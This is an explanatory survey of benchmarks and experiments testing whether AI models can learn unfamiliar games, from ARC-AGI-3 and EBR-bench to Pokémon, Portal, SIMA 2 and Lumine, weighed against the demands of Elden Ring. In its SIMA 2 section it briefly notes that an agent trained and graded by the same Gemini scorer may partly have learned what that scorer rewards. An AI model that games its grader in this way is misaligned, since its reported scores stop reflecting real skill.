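Designing 135 original games by hand takes a studio. AI GameStore, by Ying and colleagues, produces new games with less work by having a language model rewrite popular ones. Its first 100 games are based on games from the App Store and Steam charts. Each runs on new code, and 90 are private, but the ideas behind them are familiar. People who compared clips judged the rewritten games' mechanics to be very close to the originals. A model that knows the original should therefore have an advantage, and so should many people. The model also receives a description of the game, so AI GameStore tests the ability to handle novelty less severely than ARC-AGI-3 does.

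The 106 human participants each played ten games for two minutes. For the models, the game paused after every second of play while they used recent screenshots and their own notes to plan the next second in five short steps. Scores in each game were scaled so that the human median was 100, with a minimum of 1, and then combined across games using a geometric mean. The best of the seven models scored 8.5.

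That number is a geometric mean, so complete failures lower it heavily. A model that equalled the median person (100) in half of the games and made no progress (1) in the other half would score $\sqrt{100 \times 1} = 10$. The seven models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human level in the rest. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. They did about as badly in slow puzzle games as overall, so coarse control over timing can't be the main explanation. All the models date from 2025, before scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly, and current ones would probably do much better.

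*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents gg-bench, a set of games invented by a language model. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then program the games. They kept 126 after removing those that crashed, never ended or had other faults. In one, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25, and claiming a number that isn't prime also gives points to the opponent. If these games leak into training data, anyone can generate more, and the first thousand cost only $1,162.

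Each model plays 30 rounds of every game against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning, and its score is the share it wins. To make sure winning was possible, the researchers kept only games in which one trained agent beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the weaker agent as the opponent. In 2025, ordinary language models such as GPT-4o won 7% to 10% of their games, while models trained to reason step by step won 31% to 36%.

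gg-bench has no human baseline, so it isn't clear whether 36% is good. The opponents had practised their games for up to a million steps, and a person reading the rules of the prime-number game for the first time might lose most rounds too. The model also gets the complete rules and a list of legal moves, so gg-bench tests planning in a new game but not working out how the game works, which is mostly what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

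### 5,734 games that few people have played

PlaySuite, a benchmark from October 2026, relies on obscure games being unfamiliar to models. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) collected 5,734 games by independent developers from PyWeek, a game-writing competition, and itch.io, a site where anyone can publish a game. They range from simple 2D games to 3D racing and exploration. Most have no detailed walkthrough that a model could have memorised, though the researchers say only that obscurity makes memorisation less likely. Some of the games' code or descriptions could still be in a model's training data.

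The models use an ordinary keyboard and mouse, and the game pauses while they respond. If the developer didn't explain the controls, the model has to work them out. This benchmark is closer to the new-game test than the others, because people designed these games for other people and the models see only the picture and whatever instructions the developer supplied.

Writing a scoring rule for each of 5,734 games would be impractical, so another AI model watches a video of the play and looks for events such as a rise in the score, a new area or a completed objective. A fixed rule converts these events into one of five levels, from no progress to finishing the game. On 60 test videos, the AI judge was within one level of a human rater 90.4% of the time, while human raters were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. This is a lenient test, because a judge that always chose the middle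 level would be within one level of every rating except the two extremes. On a stricter measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the human raters scored only 0.62 among themselves, and adding the AI judge lowered this slightly to 0.61. The judge therefore seems about as reliable as a human rater, but human raters don't agree very well about how much progress a video shows.

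Varghese and colleagues tested 14 open models and found that they made meaningful progress in only a minority of games. The models often misjudged where things were, chose the wrong controls or failed to correct their mistakes. But all 14 were small enough for a university to run itself, with at most about 30 billion parameters, and most of the open models on ARC Prize's leaderboard also do badly. Nobody has yet reported results for Astra or Fable on PlaySuite. PlaySuite also has no human baseline, so even a good result couldn't show that a model had learned a game as fast as a person.

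### Eight rounds of practice with a board game

Unlike these benchmarks, EBR-bench gives a player plenty of time to improve. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the research organisation Epoch AI says it chose the board game Earthborne Rangers because the game is fairly obscure, takes a long time to master and consists almost entirely of cards, so a model with poor vision can still play. The player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and tries to complete missions. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours.

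The model plays these five days ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two. It has the rulebook but has to discover the objectives. Because its context fills up several times in each playthrough, it needs to write useful notes to carry specific details from one playthrough to the next.

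A high score could still come mostly from skill the model already had. Epoch AI therefore runs the same model again with only two playthroughs, both scored, and tells it to do its best immediately. If $B_{10}$ is its best scored result with eight rounds of practice and $B_2$ its best without them, the amount it learned is

$$L = B_{10} - B_2$$

Suppose two models both reach 15 objectives after practice, but without practice one reaches 14 and the other reaches 9. The first was already good at this kind of game, while the second learned a lot. Taking the better of two results both with and without practice matters, because otherwise the longer run would have more chances at a lucky score.

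In July, models completed about as many objectives after eight playthroughs of practice as they did without practice, or fewer. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The gain of five is the largest from several experiments with only a few runs each, so it may be partly luck. Still, the trend suggests models have become better at learning from their notes.

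Models also got much better at the game. GPT-6 Astra was the first to do better on average than the median person, and leading models now occasionally match the best human players. Part of Astra's early success came from one card that lets players bypass much of the travel and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. Epoch AI banned it so that the result wouldn't depend on a single trick. But finding that trick was arguably a good example of learning, and the best human player had used it too.

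The human baseline comes from 13 people whom the benchmark's creators knew personally or professionally. Some had played Earthborne Rangers before, and all 13 could stop before the tenth playthrough. People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measures their learning by comparing their first two playthroughs with their last two. The players knew the first playthroughs didn't count, which could make their improvement look larger than a model's. The baseline is good enough to show roughly how the models compare with people, but not to show that they learn as fast.

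An outside audit in July found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant stories instead of strategies and didn't correct notes that contradicted each other, which is a weakness in any long game. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes organised part of the ability it is testing.

### How far is this from Elden Ring?

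The benchmarks differ from Elden Ring in length, in speed and in how much they explain.

| Game or benchmark | Playing time for a person | Does the game wait for the model? | What the player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 8 minutes per solved game | Yes | A coloured grid, no rules |
| AI GameStore | 2 minutes per game | Yes | Screenshots and a description |
| gg-bench | Not measured | Yes | All the rules and legal moves |
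| PlaySuite | Not measured | Yes | Screenshots and sometimes the controls |
| EBR-bench | 20 to 40 hours for ten playthroughs | Yes | A rulebook and text |
| Elden Ring | Dozens of hours | No | Picture, sound and few instructions |

ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence about how well models work out unexplained rules, which is one thing Elden Ring requires. Togelius and his co-authors argued that language models succeed at famous games largely because people build elaborate harnesses for them. Astra is a counterexample, at least for small games, because its harness contained no information about the games it played.

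AVO, however, needed only about 265 moves per public game, and the 180,000 decisions in 50 hours of Elden Ring are nearly 700 times as many. If Astra made about as many moves in each hidden game as AVO did in each public one, each move cost a little over a dollar, and 180,000 decisions would cost more than $200,000. The hidden games are probably longer, which would lower the estimate, but an agent still couldn't reason about every step in Elden Ring as carefully as it does in ARC-AGI-3.

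Mistakes are also easier to repair in a small game. In ARC-AGI-3 the player can often undo a move, and the same moves always have the same effect. In Elden Ring, a player who spends runes on the wrong attributes may notice only hours later, when the notes from that decision are among hundreds of others. EBR-bench comes closest to testing this kind of learning, but the models' gains from practice there are also the newest and least certain.

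Large models such as GPT-5.6 Sol play much worse when a game keeps running while they think, and none of the five benchmarks here would have detected that weakness. A model that can solve ARC-AGI-3 could probably work out after a few deaths that Margit pauses mid-swing, and write that down, but it would still have to see his arm move and press the button in time.

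## How far do general-purpose models get in commercial video games?

By December 2026, general-purpose models had completed several Pokémon games and the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal. But Pokémon waits for the player's next move, and in Portal a tool froze the game while the model thought. Players have also been writing guides to both for many years. Large models still do badly in fast games that keep running while they think, and nobody appears to have published a serious attempt to play Elden Ring with one.

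### Knowing Pokémon by heart and getting lost in it

Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, hardly tests reflexes. The player walks around a map of square tiles, collects creatures and uses them in turn-based battles. Most people take a few dozen hours to finish the game, which requires winning eight badges from gym leaders and then beating a final series of trainers.

Claude models began playing Pokémon Red in public in early 2025. Their training data covered the game, and they could name the gym leaders, but they were stuck in the same few places for most of the year, mainly because they couldn't reliably read the screen. The first of them had trouble telling doors, trees and people apart. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, recognised buildings at once but still overlooked things it wasn't looking for. At one gym, the player has to cut down a small tree that blocks the entrance.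 Claude recognised that cutting was involved, but it spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the building and trying to cut through the roof. When it returned much later, it found the tree almost immediately.

False notes also caused trouble, and one could send Claude back to the same dead end for days. With a correct note, Claude could repeat a route about as well as a person would.

Other models had similar weaknesses in other games. In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith describes giving seven agents a Linux computer each and telling them to complete as many games as possible in a week, playing three hours a day. They completed none. GPT-5 chose Minesweeper but couldn't see the board accurately enough to play it. OpenAI's o3 spent nearly the whole week searching for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist, because old to-do items were still in its memory. Gemini 2.5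 Pro tried more than 19 games and gave up on most of them after mistaking its own misplaced clicks for bugs. The organisers told it to assume the mistakes were its own, which helped for a while, but Gemini gradually lost the advice as it rewrote its notes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless finished Pokémon Blue, a near-identical version of Red, in 2025, with a much more helpful harness. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) lists pathfinding tools, game-specific hints and a memory. GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon Crystal in about 108 hours with a lighter harness. Claude's harness stayed fairly simple, although Binksmith points out that it also included a pathfinding tool. The companies' Pokémon results are therefore a poor guide to whose model was better.

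In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that tracks AI forecasts, reports that it took about 112,000 steps over several months. A month later, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red with much the same map and gym leaders, so a model that had read about either game had a head start in both. The blog gives no cost for either run.

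Fifty hours is not far from what a typical ten-year-old would need, in the blog's estimate. It also compares the computing involved, putting a child's brain at roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second and a leading model at about $4 \times 10^{11}$ per token, a token being a short piece of text. Over 50 hours, the child's brain would perform

$$50 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} = 1.8 \times 10^{20}$$

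operations, and Fable would have to process about 450 million tokens to match that. On this measure the model probably learned the game more cheaply than the child. Both figures are very rough, however, and they count only the computing done during play. Chollet's definition also charges a system for what it had before it began, and Fable began with nearly thirty years of other people's advice about Pokémon. The child has had ten years of practice at seeing, which is exactly what the earlier models lacked.

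The Pokémon runs are good evidence that models can now pursue a goal for dozens of hours without losing track of it. Because the models started with information about where to go, the runs are only weak evidence of how models perform in unfamiliar games.

### Four times slower than the record

Whether a player finishes a game is a coarse measure, because quick and slow players can get the same result. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) measures how quickly a model can reach a goal in nine games and compares that with the human record. All the models use the same general-purpose coding harness, with reasoning effort set to maximum.

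In Pokémon Blue, the goal is the first badge, and only three of the models got there:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

The models' time of 44 minutes is four times the record, but the record holder knows every step of the route, and someone playing Pokémon for the first time could easily need longer than the models did. Fujinuma and colleagues also describe the game as running while the model chooses its moves, so some of the 44 minutes may be time spent choosing moves. The comparison with the record shows how far the models are from mastery. Testing whether they learn as fast as ordinary players would require a comparison with ordinary players.

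A second part of the benchmark gives better evidence about learning. The model writes out every button press for a whole run without seeing the screen, finds out whether the run reached the goal and how long it took, then edits the list and tries again, up to 200 times. On one platform level, the researchers gave seven models a successful but slow run of 9,498 frames to improve, and the models reduced it to between 8,412 and 9,428 frames. Without the example, five out of six models finished the level about four or five times faster than they had with it, and the sixth never finished.

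The models seem to have searched less for a much better route because they already had one that worked. The same thing probably happened in Pokémon, where they started from Opus 5's run, at 396% of the record time, and were still near 395% after all their edits. This habit would be a handicap in Elden Ring, where a player can get through the early areas with a poor weapon and badly chosen attributes but then has to be willing to abandon that whole approach.

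The models came closest to a human record in SuperTux, an open-source imitation of Super Mario, where their best runs took 18% longer than the record. Fujinuma and colleagues included SuperTux because the training data is likely to contain far fewer guides to it, so the result suggests that models can find fast routes without having read about them. But fewer people compete for the SuperTux record than for the Mario one, so the models may have come closer partly because the record is easier to approach.

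### A card game that came out in March

Slay the Spire 2 went on sale in March 2026, so it was one of the few well-known games that existing models couldn't have read guides to. The player climbs through a series of fights, spending limited energy on cards drawn from a deck that grows along the way, and starts again after dying. The game waits for each move. The blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) reports that one evening of play cost $100 in credits.

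The blog Planned Obsolescence reports results from Agentic STS, a project whose developers had tuned its harness heavily for Slay the Spire. The agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at Ascension 2, two levels up, where the game adds handicaps. The true success rate at Ascension 2 is unlikely to be above about 13%, so the drop is real, even though ten runs are too few to estimate the rate at the lowest difficulty precisely. According to the blog, this performance is well below that of a top player with 50 hours of practice, although the agents probably didn't get that much practice.

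The first Slay the Spire has been out for years, and an agent tested by Epoch AI did better in it than in the sequel, though still far below the best human players. The sequel is therefore the more useful test. But playing the first game, or training on text about it, teaches most of what to expect in the second. A model that wins at the sequel has handled new cards and enemies in a familiar kind of game.

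### Twenty-four hours in Portal

Portal is a first-person puzzle game from 2007. The player has a device that makes two linked holes in walls, floors or ceilings. Anything that enters one comes out of the other at the same speed, so a player can drop into a hole in the floor and shoot out of a wall and across a gap. A model playing Portal has to understand three-dimensional space and aim accurately.

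In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished all of Portal. The run was set up by a hobbyist called CozyBlaze, not OpenAI, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*. CozyBlaze used a modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program that can freeze the game, and a standard connection for passing the model's commands to it. The game stayed frozen while Astra worked out each sequence of moves, then ran in real time while the sequence played. Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help.

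The run took about 3,300 calls and 24 hours, or about 26 seconds per call. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost at $571, or about 17 cents per call. CozyBlaze's $200 monthly subscription covered that cost. The published video lasts about two hours, so it omits most of the attempt.

Astra may well have known the solutions to most of Portal's rooms, since it is one of the most famous puzzle games ever made and written solutions to every room have been online for almost twenty years. This makes it hard to accept Notebookcheck's description of Astra as exploring an unfamiliar environment. Still, the Pokémon runs showed that such knowledge is of little use to a model that can't see properly. Even with instructions to put one hole high on the far wall and jump into the other from a ledge, the model would still have to find the ledge,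 aim at the wall and land in the right place. The run is therefore fairly strong evidence that Astra can find its way around a 3D space when it has time to think.

Portal is much less demanding than Elden Ring in other respects. The rooms come in a fixed order, each has an exit, and the player carries almost nothing from one to the next. The player never has to decide that a room is too hard for now and come back hours later. CozyBlaze also plays down the result and doesn't call it a benchmark.

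Astra's other well-known performances in games didn't depend on the on-screen image. Downing reported that in World of Warcraft it worked from network data and the server's files. In StarCraft, it wrote a program to play the game.

### Nineteen seconds to answer half a second

Pausing the game removes the main difficulty large models have with action games, which is that they respond too slowly. Suppose an enemy raises its sword and strikes half a second later. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react, which leaves just enough time to press a button. GPT-6.1 Sol takes about 19 seconds per response, so it would have to be about 38 times faster to respond within that half second.

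Luck doesn't help much either. If a roll protects the character for $r$ seconds and the model rolls once every $d$ seconds, the chance that a blow at a random moment falls within the protected time is

$$\frac{r}{d} = \frac{0.4}{19} \approx 2\%$$

with a protected time of 0.4 seconds.

VideoGameBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests models on ten games, including Doom II, a Zelda game and three that the researchers keep secret. The model sees only the raw screen and gets a short description of the goal and controls. Its score for each game is how far it gets, based on checkpoints from video walkthroughs. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48% when the games kept running while the models decided what to do. In a version of the benchmark that pauses the game during those decisions, the best score was 1.6%.

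Pausing the games while the models think probably didn't improve their play, even though the score rose from 0.48% to 1.6%. The 0.48% came from reaching a single checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, averaged over ten games. The paused version has only three test games, including Kirby's Dream Land, and 4.8% averaged over three games is exactly 1.6%. With unlimited time to think, the models of early 2025 apparently reached only that same checkpoint. All of them scored zero on the secret games, but they also scored zero on nearly all the public ones, so the result doesn't show whether unfamiliarity made them play worse.

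A year later, models were better at playing paused games but still well behind people. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 170 short tasks in 34 browser games, including Pac-Man and Tetris. The game paused while a model thought, and models and people had 100 actions per task. Gemini 3 Flash did best, using ready-made commands such as "jump" instead of individual keys.

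| Type of game | Gemini 3 Flash | New player | Practised player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 5.7% | 45.7% | 65.7% |
| Platform | 25.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Puzzle | 25.7% | 51.4% | 68.6% |
| Runner | 32.5% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Simulation | 10.0% | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| All tasks | 21.2% | 55.3% | 77.1% |

The human scores come from only two people, both postgraduate students in computer science, so another new player could easily have scored ten points more or less. The gap between the model and the new player is too large for that to matter. It was widest in the simulation games, which include a Minecraft imitation and are the most open-ended of the set. Even without the time pressure, progress across the models was also poor in simple games that test timing, such as dropping a moving block onto a tower.

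Ouyang and colleagues also ran two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL with the games running continuously. Surprisingly, the larger one completed slightly more tasks in real time (17.1%) than when the games paused between actions (14.1%). The limit of 100 actions explains this. With pauses, 100 actions of up to half a second each add up to less than a minute of play. In real time, the model took about six seconds per action, so it got about ten minutes. A character that dies starts again and keeps its best progress, so a slow model gets many more chances. The researchers warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly, so GameWorld can't be used to measure how much latency hurts performance.

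Luo and colleagues' comparison is better for that purpose, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost about two-thirds of its score when the games no longer paused while it thought. In 2025, pausing made little difference because the models couldn't play even with the extra time. The best models can now play reasonably well with time to think, but without pauses they lose most of their score because they are too slow.

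Recent attempts by hobbyists had similar results. In *I Let ChatGPT Play Crysis*, Fiksdahl (2026) connected ChatGPT to a remastered version of the 2007 shooter. It killed one enemy and then died, and he wouldn't call the result playable. In November, *From 8086 to AI* (Astbury, 2026) described getting an AI to play Xenon 2, a spaceship shooter from 1989. It beat a boss, but another time it was stuck against a rock for several minutes. Models running on Astbury's own computer avoided the delay of sending pictures over the internet, but they didn't steer.

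Giving a model more memory can slow it down further. When GameWorld gave Qwen3-VL the last two rounds of play as well as the current screen, the model's time per action with keyboard controls rose from about 7 seconds to 13, and its progress fell slightly. Elden Ring requires both a long memory and quick reactions, so a harness for it would probably have to handle them separately, with a small, fast component to dodge attacks.

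The model could perhaps build that part itself. After dying to Margit a few times, it could write a short program that detects when his arm comes down and presses the roll button. Testers would have to decide whether to allow this. It seems fair if the model writes the program during the test and the program uses only the picture, because people also turn slow reasoning into a reflex through practice.

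### The nearest relative of Elden Ring

Black Myth: Wukong is a Chinese action game with boss fights like those in Elden Ring, where the player has to learn an enemy's attacks and dodge them. In *Can VLMs Play Action Role-Playing Games?*, Chen, Bu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 12 tasks from the game's first chapter. The models are long out of date, but the study is still unusually relevant because the game came out in August 2024, after all three models, so they can't have learned its fights from players' guides.

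The researchers paused the game with its photo mode while the models computed their next actions. The models relied heavily on a harness that detected people and objects on the screen, tracked the health bar and provided ready-made commands for attacking, dodging and healing. They could also combine dodges and light attacks into new sequences and save them for later.

One boss, Bullguard, raises his axe and chops three times in a row. The agent noticed the pattern and saved a response of four dodges followed by five attacks. It later improved this by attacking between the dodges. People learn Margit's delayed swings in much the same way, so this was a small example of learning a boss fight from experience.

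The agents beat Bullguard in 20% of attempts on average, compared with about 16% for new human players. With five attempts per model, 20% is three wins in 15, too few to show that the agents were better than people. The game also paused for the agents but not for the people. A harder enemy defeated nearly all the agents and human players, and Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' losses partly to the models' slowness. Even with the pauses, the agent saw only frames about a second or more apart, so it could miss the start of an attack.

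In this study, the agents had more trouble reaching the boss, Bullguard, than fighting him. They had five minutes to walk to him from the starting point, through an area with no map and many invisible walls. People did this easily, but the agents never succeeded unaided. When the researchers let GPT-4o look up recordings of people playing the same stretch and use them as a guide, it succeeded in two of five attempts.

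Astra's run through Portal suggests that models now have much less trouble with walking, though Portal's rooms are compact and these games have large areas of wilderness. Repeating the Wukong tasks with a 2026 model would be an easy way to check whether the improvement holds there, but nobody seems to have done it.

A paused attempt at Elden Ring looks affordable. If a new player needs four hours for Portal and 50 for Elden Ring, and the number of calls grows in proportion, Astra would need about 41,000 calls, $7,000 and 12 or 13 days. Boss fights need more decisions per minute than puzzles, so the real figures would be higher, perhaps by several times. An AI company could still easily afford that, though it would be a lot for a hobbyist, so the lack of a published attempt may mean only that nobody has tried, or that people have tried and not published their failures.

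Some system has come close to meeting most of Elden Ring's demands separately:

| What Elden Ring demands | Closest result by a general-purpose model | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping at one goal for dozens of hours | Claude Fable finishing Pokémon FireRed | Turn-based fights and decades of guides |
| Finding a way through 3D spaces | GPT-6 Astra finishing Portal | Paused play, small rooms in a fixed order |
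| Working out unexplained rules | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Paused play, games lasting minutes |
| Learning a boss's attacks | The Wukong agents against Bullguard | Paused play and ready-made commands |
| Improving after many failures | Claude Opus 5.5 in Earthborne Rangers | A card game in text, with the rulebook |
| Dodging while the game runs | No reliable result by a large model | |

Before Opus 5.5, Epoch AI had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 barely improved over 30 playthroughs of the card game Earthborne Rangers. Models that learn so little from repeated play would struggle badly against a video game boss that people expect to fight 30 times.

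No general-purpose model has met all these demands at once in one game, familiar or unseen. Pausing the game would remove the last row of the table and leave five that are a reasonable test for current models, but human players don't take that easier test. Combining the demands also creates difficulties that are absent from the separate results. In Elden Ring, a player who keeps losing to a boss has to work out whether the cause is slow dodging, a weak character or having come to the wrong place. Each cause needs a different response, and the player isn't told which one applies.

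## Does training on many games help with a game never played?

Training on other games helps with a new one, mainly with things most games share, such as steering a camera, walking to a marked place and using menus. The longest reported run in an unseen game appears to be the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which an agent called Lumine completed in seven hours. No published agent has finished a long game it wasn't trained on.

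These agents differ from a model like Astra in a harness. Their developers retrain a fairly small model to produce key presses and mouse movements directly, many times a second, so some of the agents can play without pausing the game.

### From recorded play to key presses

The training usually starts with recordings of people playing. For its game-playing agent SIMA, Google DeepMind (2024) recorded players in pairs, one playing while the other watched and gave instructions. Others played freely, then watched their recordings and wrote instructions that would have led to their actions. Each recording combines an instruction, the screen images and the player's key presses. In imitation learning, the model predicts the key presses from the instruction and images, and the training algorithm corrects it when it is wrong.

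Copying people this way has a trap. *Game-TARS* (2025), on an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that in over 90% of steps a player simply continues the previous action, such as holding down W to walk. A model that always repeated itself would therefore predict very well and never open a door. ByteDance's solution was to give each step $t$ the weight

$$\omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t - 1}$$

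where $k_t$ is the number of steps in a row, including this one, in which the player has done the same thing. Ten steps of walking forward then count as about two, while the moment when the player lets go of W counts in full. ByteDance also asked players to think aloud, and turned their speech into text so that the model could learn to reason at moments of decision.

Paying people to play is expensive, so *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos that were already online. Some players show a small picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with each button lighting up as they press it. The researchers trained software to read the buttons from this picture, which it did correctly about 96% of the time. They collected 40,000 hours of usable play from more than 1,000 games, and hid the controller picture from the model so that it couldn't read the button presses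 from it. About 35% of those hours are action role-playing games, Elden Ring's genre.

Developers often add reinforcement learning after training a model on recordings. DeepMind did this for SIMA 2, released in November 2025, by letting a small Gemini model attempt tasks that software could check, for example by looking for a message on the screen.

### SIMA 2 against first-time players

DeepMind tested the first SIMA in 2024 by leaving one game out of its training. On average, the agent did nearly as well in the missing game as an agent trained on that game alone. But the tasks typically took about ten seconds. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) gives "go to the spaceship" as an example. Nearly matching the single-game agent is also a modest achievement if that agent isn't very good.

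DeepMind later made its tests much harder. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games used for training, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. These people knew the games but had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. They did better without the limits, so 71% understates what an experienced player can do.

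Game training clearly made a difference. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that without game training, the small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of similar tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, two games from which it had no recordings. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft it completed 26 of 50 types of task, while the first SIMA completed two. The agent had many attempts at each type and apparently needed only one success, so this isn't a 52% success rate. Minecraft is also a weak test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game, since Gemini's training data surely includes a great deal about it.

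For a human baseline, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On a subset of the tasks, these players succeeded 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time player, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agents tended to explore badly.

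The team counted only people's first attempts, because within two or three tasks people had learned the game's mechanics and layout and were no longer beginners. This is a sensible way to compare starting points, but it leaves out the rapid learning that the new-game test is meant to measure. SIMA 2 would have had trouble matching that learning without more training.

### Practice without human recordings

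SIMA 2 can also improve by practising in a new game. One Gemini model sets a task that looks achievable, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process.

SIMA 2 at first reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. The same scoring system trained and graded the agent, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini rewards. A related experiment is more convincing because it provides a separate check. Gemini set tasks aimed at progress in the game, and a person then directed the improved agent through the game's early stages. The agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before.

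This is probably the closest any of these agents has come to the new-game test, because it learned from its own play. But the team plots improvement against rounds of training instead of hours of practice, so the results don't show whether it learned as fast as a person.

The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates a 3D world and updates it as the player moves. SIMA 2 practised in generated cities and then did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes too. The tasks were mainly navigation, such as walking to a red mushroom. Generated worlds could provide unlimited variety, but finding a mushroom is much simpler than learning a game's rules. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes a more ambitious kind of transfer, in which the agent applies what it knows about "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another.

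### Lumine, trained on a single game

ByteDance's Lumine, an agent trained on a single game, raises the question of whether training on many games is necessary. In *Lumine*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it on Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy game, using 1,731 hours of ordinary play, 200 hours with instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. The agent processes the screen five times a second and plays in real time.

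The researchers then put Lumine into three other games without retraining it or changing its prompt:

| Game | How it differs from Genshin Impact | Lumine | New human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | Very similar | 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter | Turn-based fights, no jumping | 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Black Myth: Wukong | Realistic graphics, much harder fights | Failed longer tasks | Not reported |

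Wuthering Waves came out after the training cutoff of Lumine's underlying model, so the model is unlikely to have read about it. Lumine sometimes misread the prompt to press F as E, and in its reasoning it called monsters by their Genshin names. The human times are rough averages from five people, some of whom skipped the story while others read it all, so a six-minute difference isn't meaningful.

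In Star Rail, Lumine kept trying to jump across gaps, although the game has no jump. It got through fights partly because some keys happened to match Genshin's. After losing to the final boss several times, it lowered the difficulty and barely won. The run was clumsy, but it lasted seven hours, far longer than any other test here.

Lumine depends heavily on quest markers, which show players where to go. In Genshin, when the direct route to a marker was blocked, it often started a detour, forgot why and walked back. Its short-term memory covers only four seconds, though it also keeps its written reasoning. Its reliance on markers resembles that of the simple program the writer on Skyrim imagined, which walks from one marker to the next. Elden Ring has no such markers.

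Wukong is the closest of the three to Elden Ring. In Wukong, Lumine could walk and fight at a basic level but got stuck on invisible walls. When the health bar disappeared during exploration, Lumine mistook gameplay for a cutscene and waited for it to end. It also couldn't heal its character, which is usually fatal in a game like this.

### Twenty-second scores and thirty hours of recordings

Game-TARS trained on more than 20,000 hours of play from about 500 games. Its makers tested it on four unseen browser games, including a racing game and Temple Run, in which the player runs along a path and avoids obstacles. It did about as well as people new to the games, and better in two of them. But the game paused while the model thought, and two of the four scores covered only 20 seconds of play. The published score was the best of five runs. The human scores were also people's best, which makes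 the comparison fairer, but neither set of scores shows typical play.

*Game-TARS* has better evidence that other games help. When ByteDance added a large amount of data from other games to the training, success on Minecraft tasks rose from 42% to 65%. Minecraft was already in the training data, though, so this shows that variety helps an agent learn a game it also trains on.

Magne and colleagues removed one game from NitroGen's training, then trained the model further on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical model that had only the data from the one game. With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, the earlier training had these effects:

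| Type of task | Relative improvement in success |
|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Mechanics specific to the game | 5% |

These are relative gains, so a 52% improvement would turn a success rate of 30% into about 46%. The pattern makes sense because dodging and walking are similar in many games, while a special mechanic has to be learned from the game that has it. By the time of this test, NitroGen had trained on 30 hours of other people playing the game, which the new-game test would forbid, so the claim in its announcement that it "transfers effectively to unseen games" needs qualifying. Magne and colleagues also paused the game for each decision, and NitroGen reacts to a single picture without planning ahead.

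### Agents from 2026

Luo and colleagues describe several newer agents, including Gamer, the 8-billion-parameter model that lost only about four points when games kept running while it computed its next action. On two quests left out of its training, Gamer reached 80% and 84% of the milestones after reinforcement learning, up from 34% and 48% before its later training. The improvement is large, but both quests came from Star Rail, a game it had trained on for many hours.

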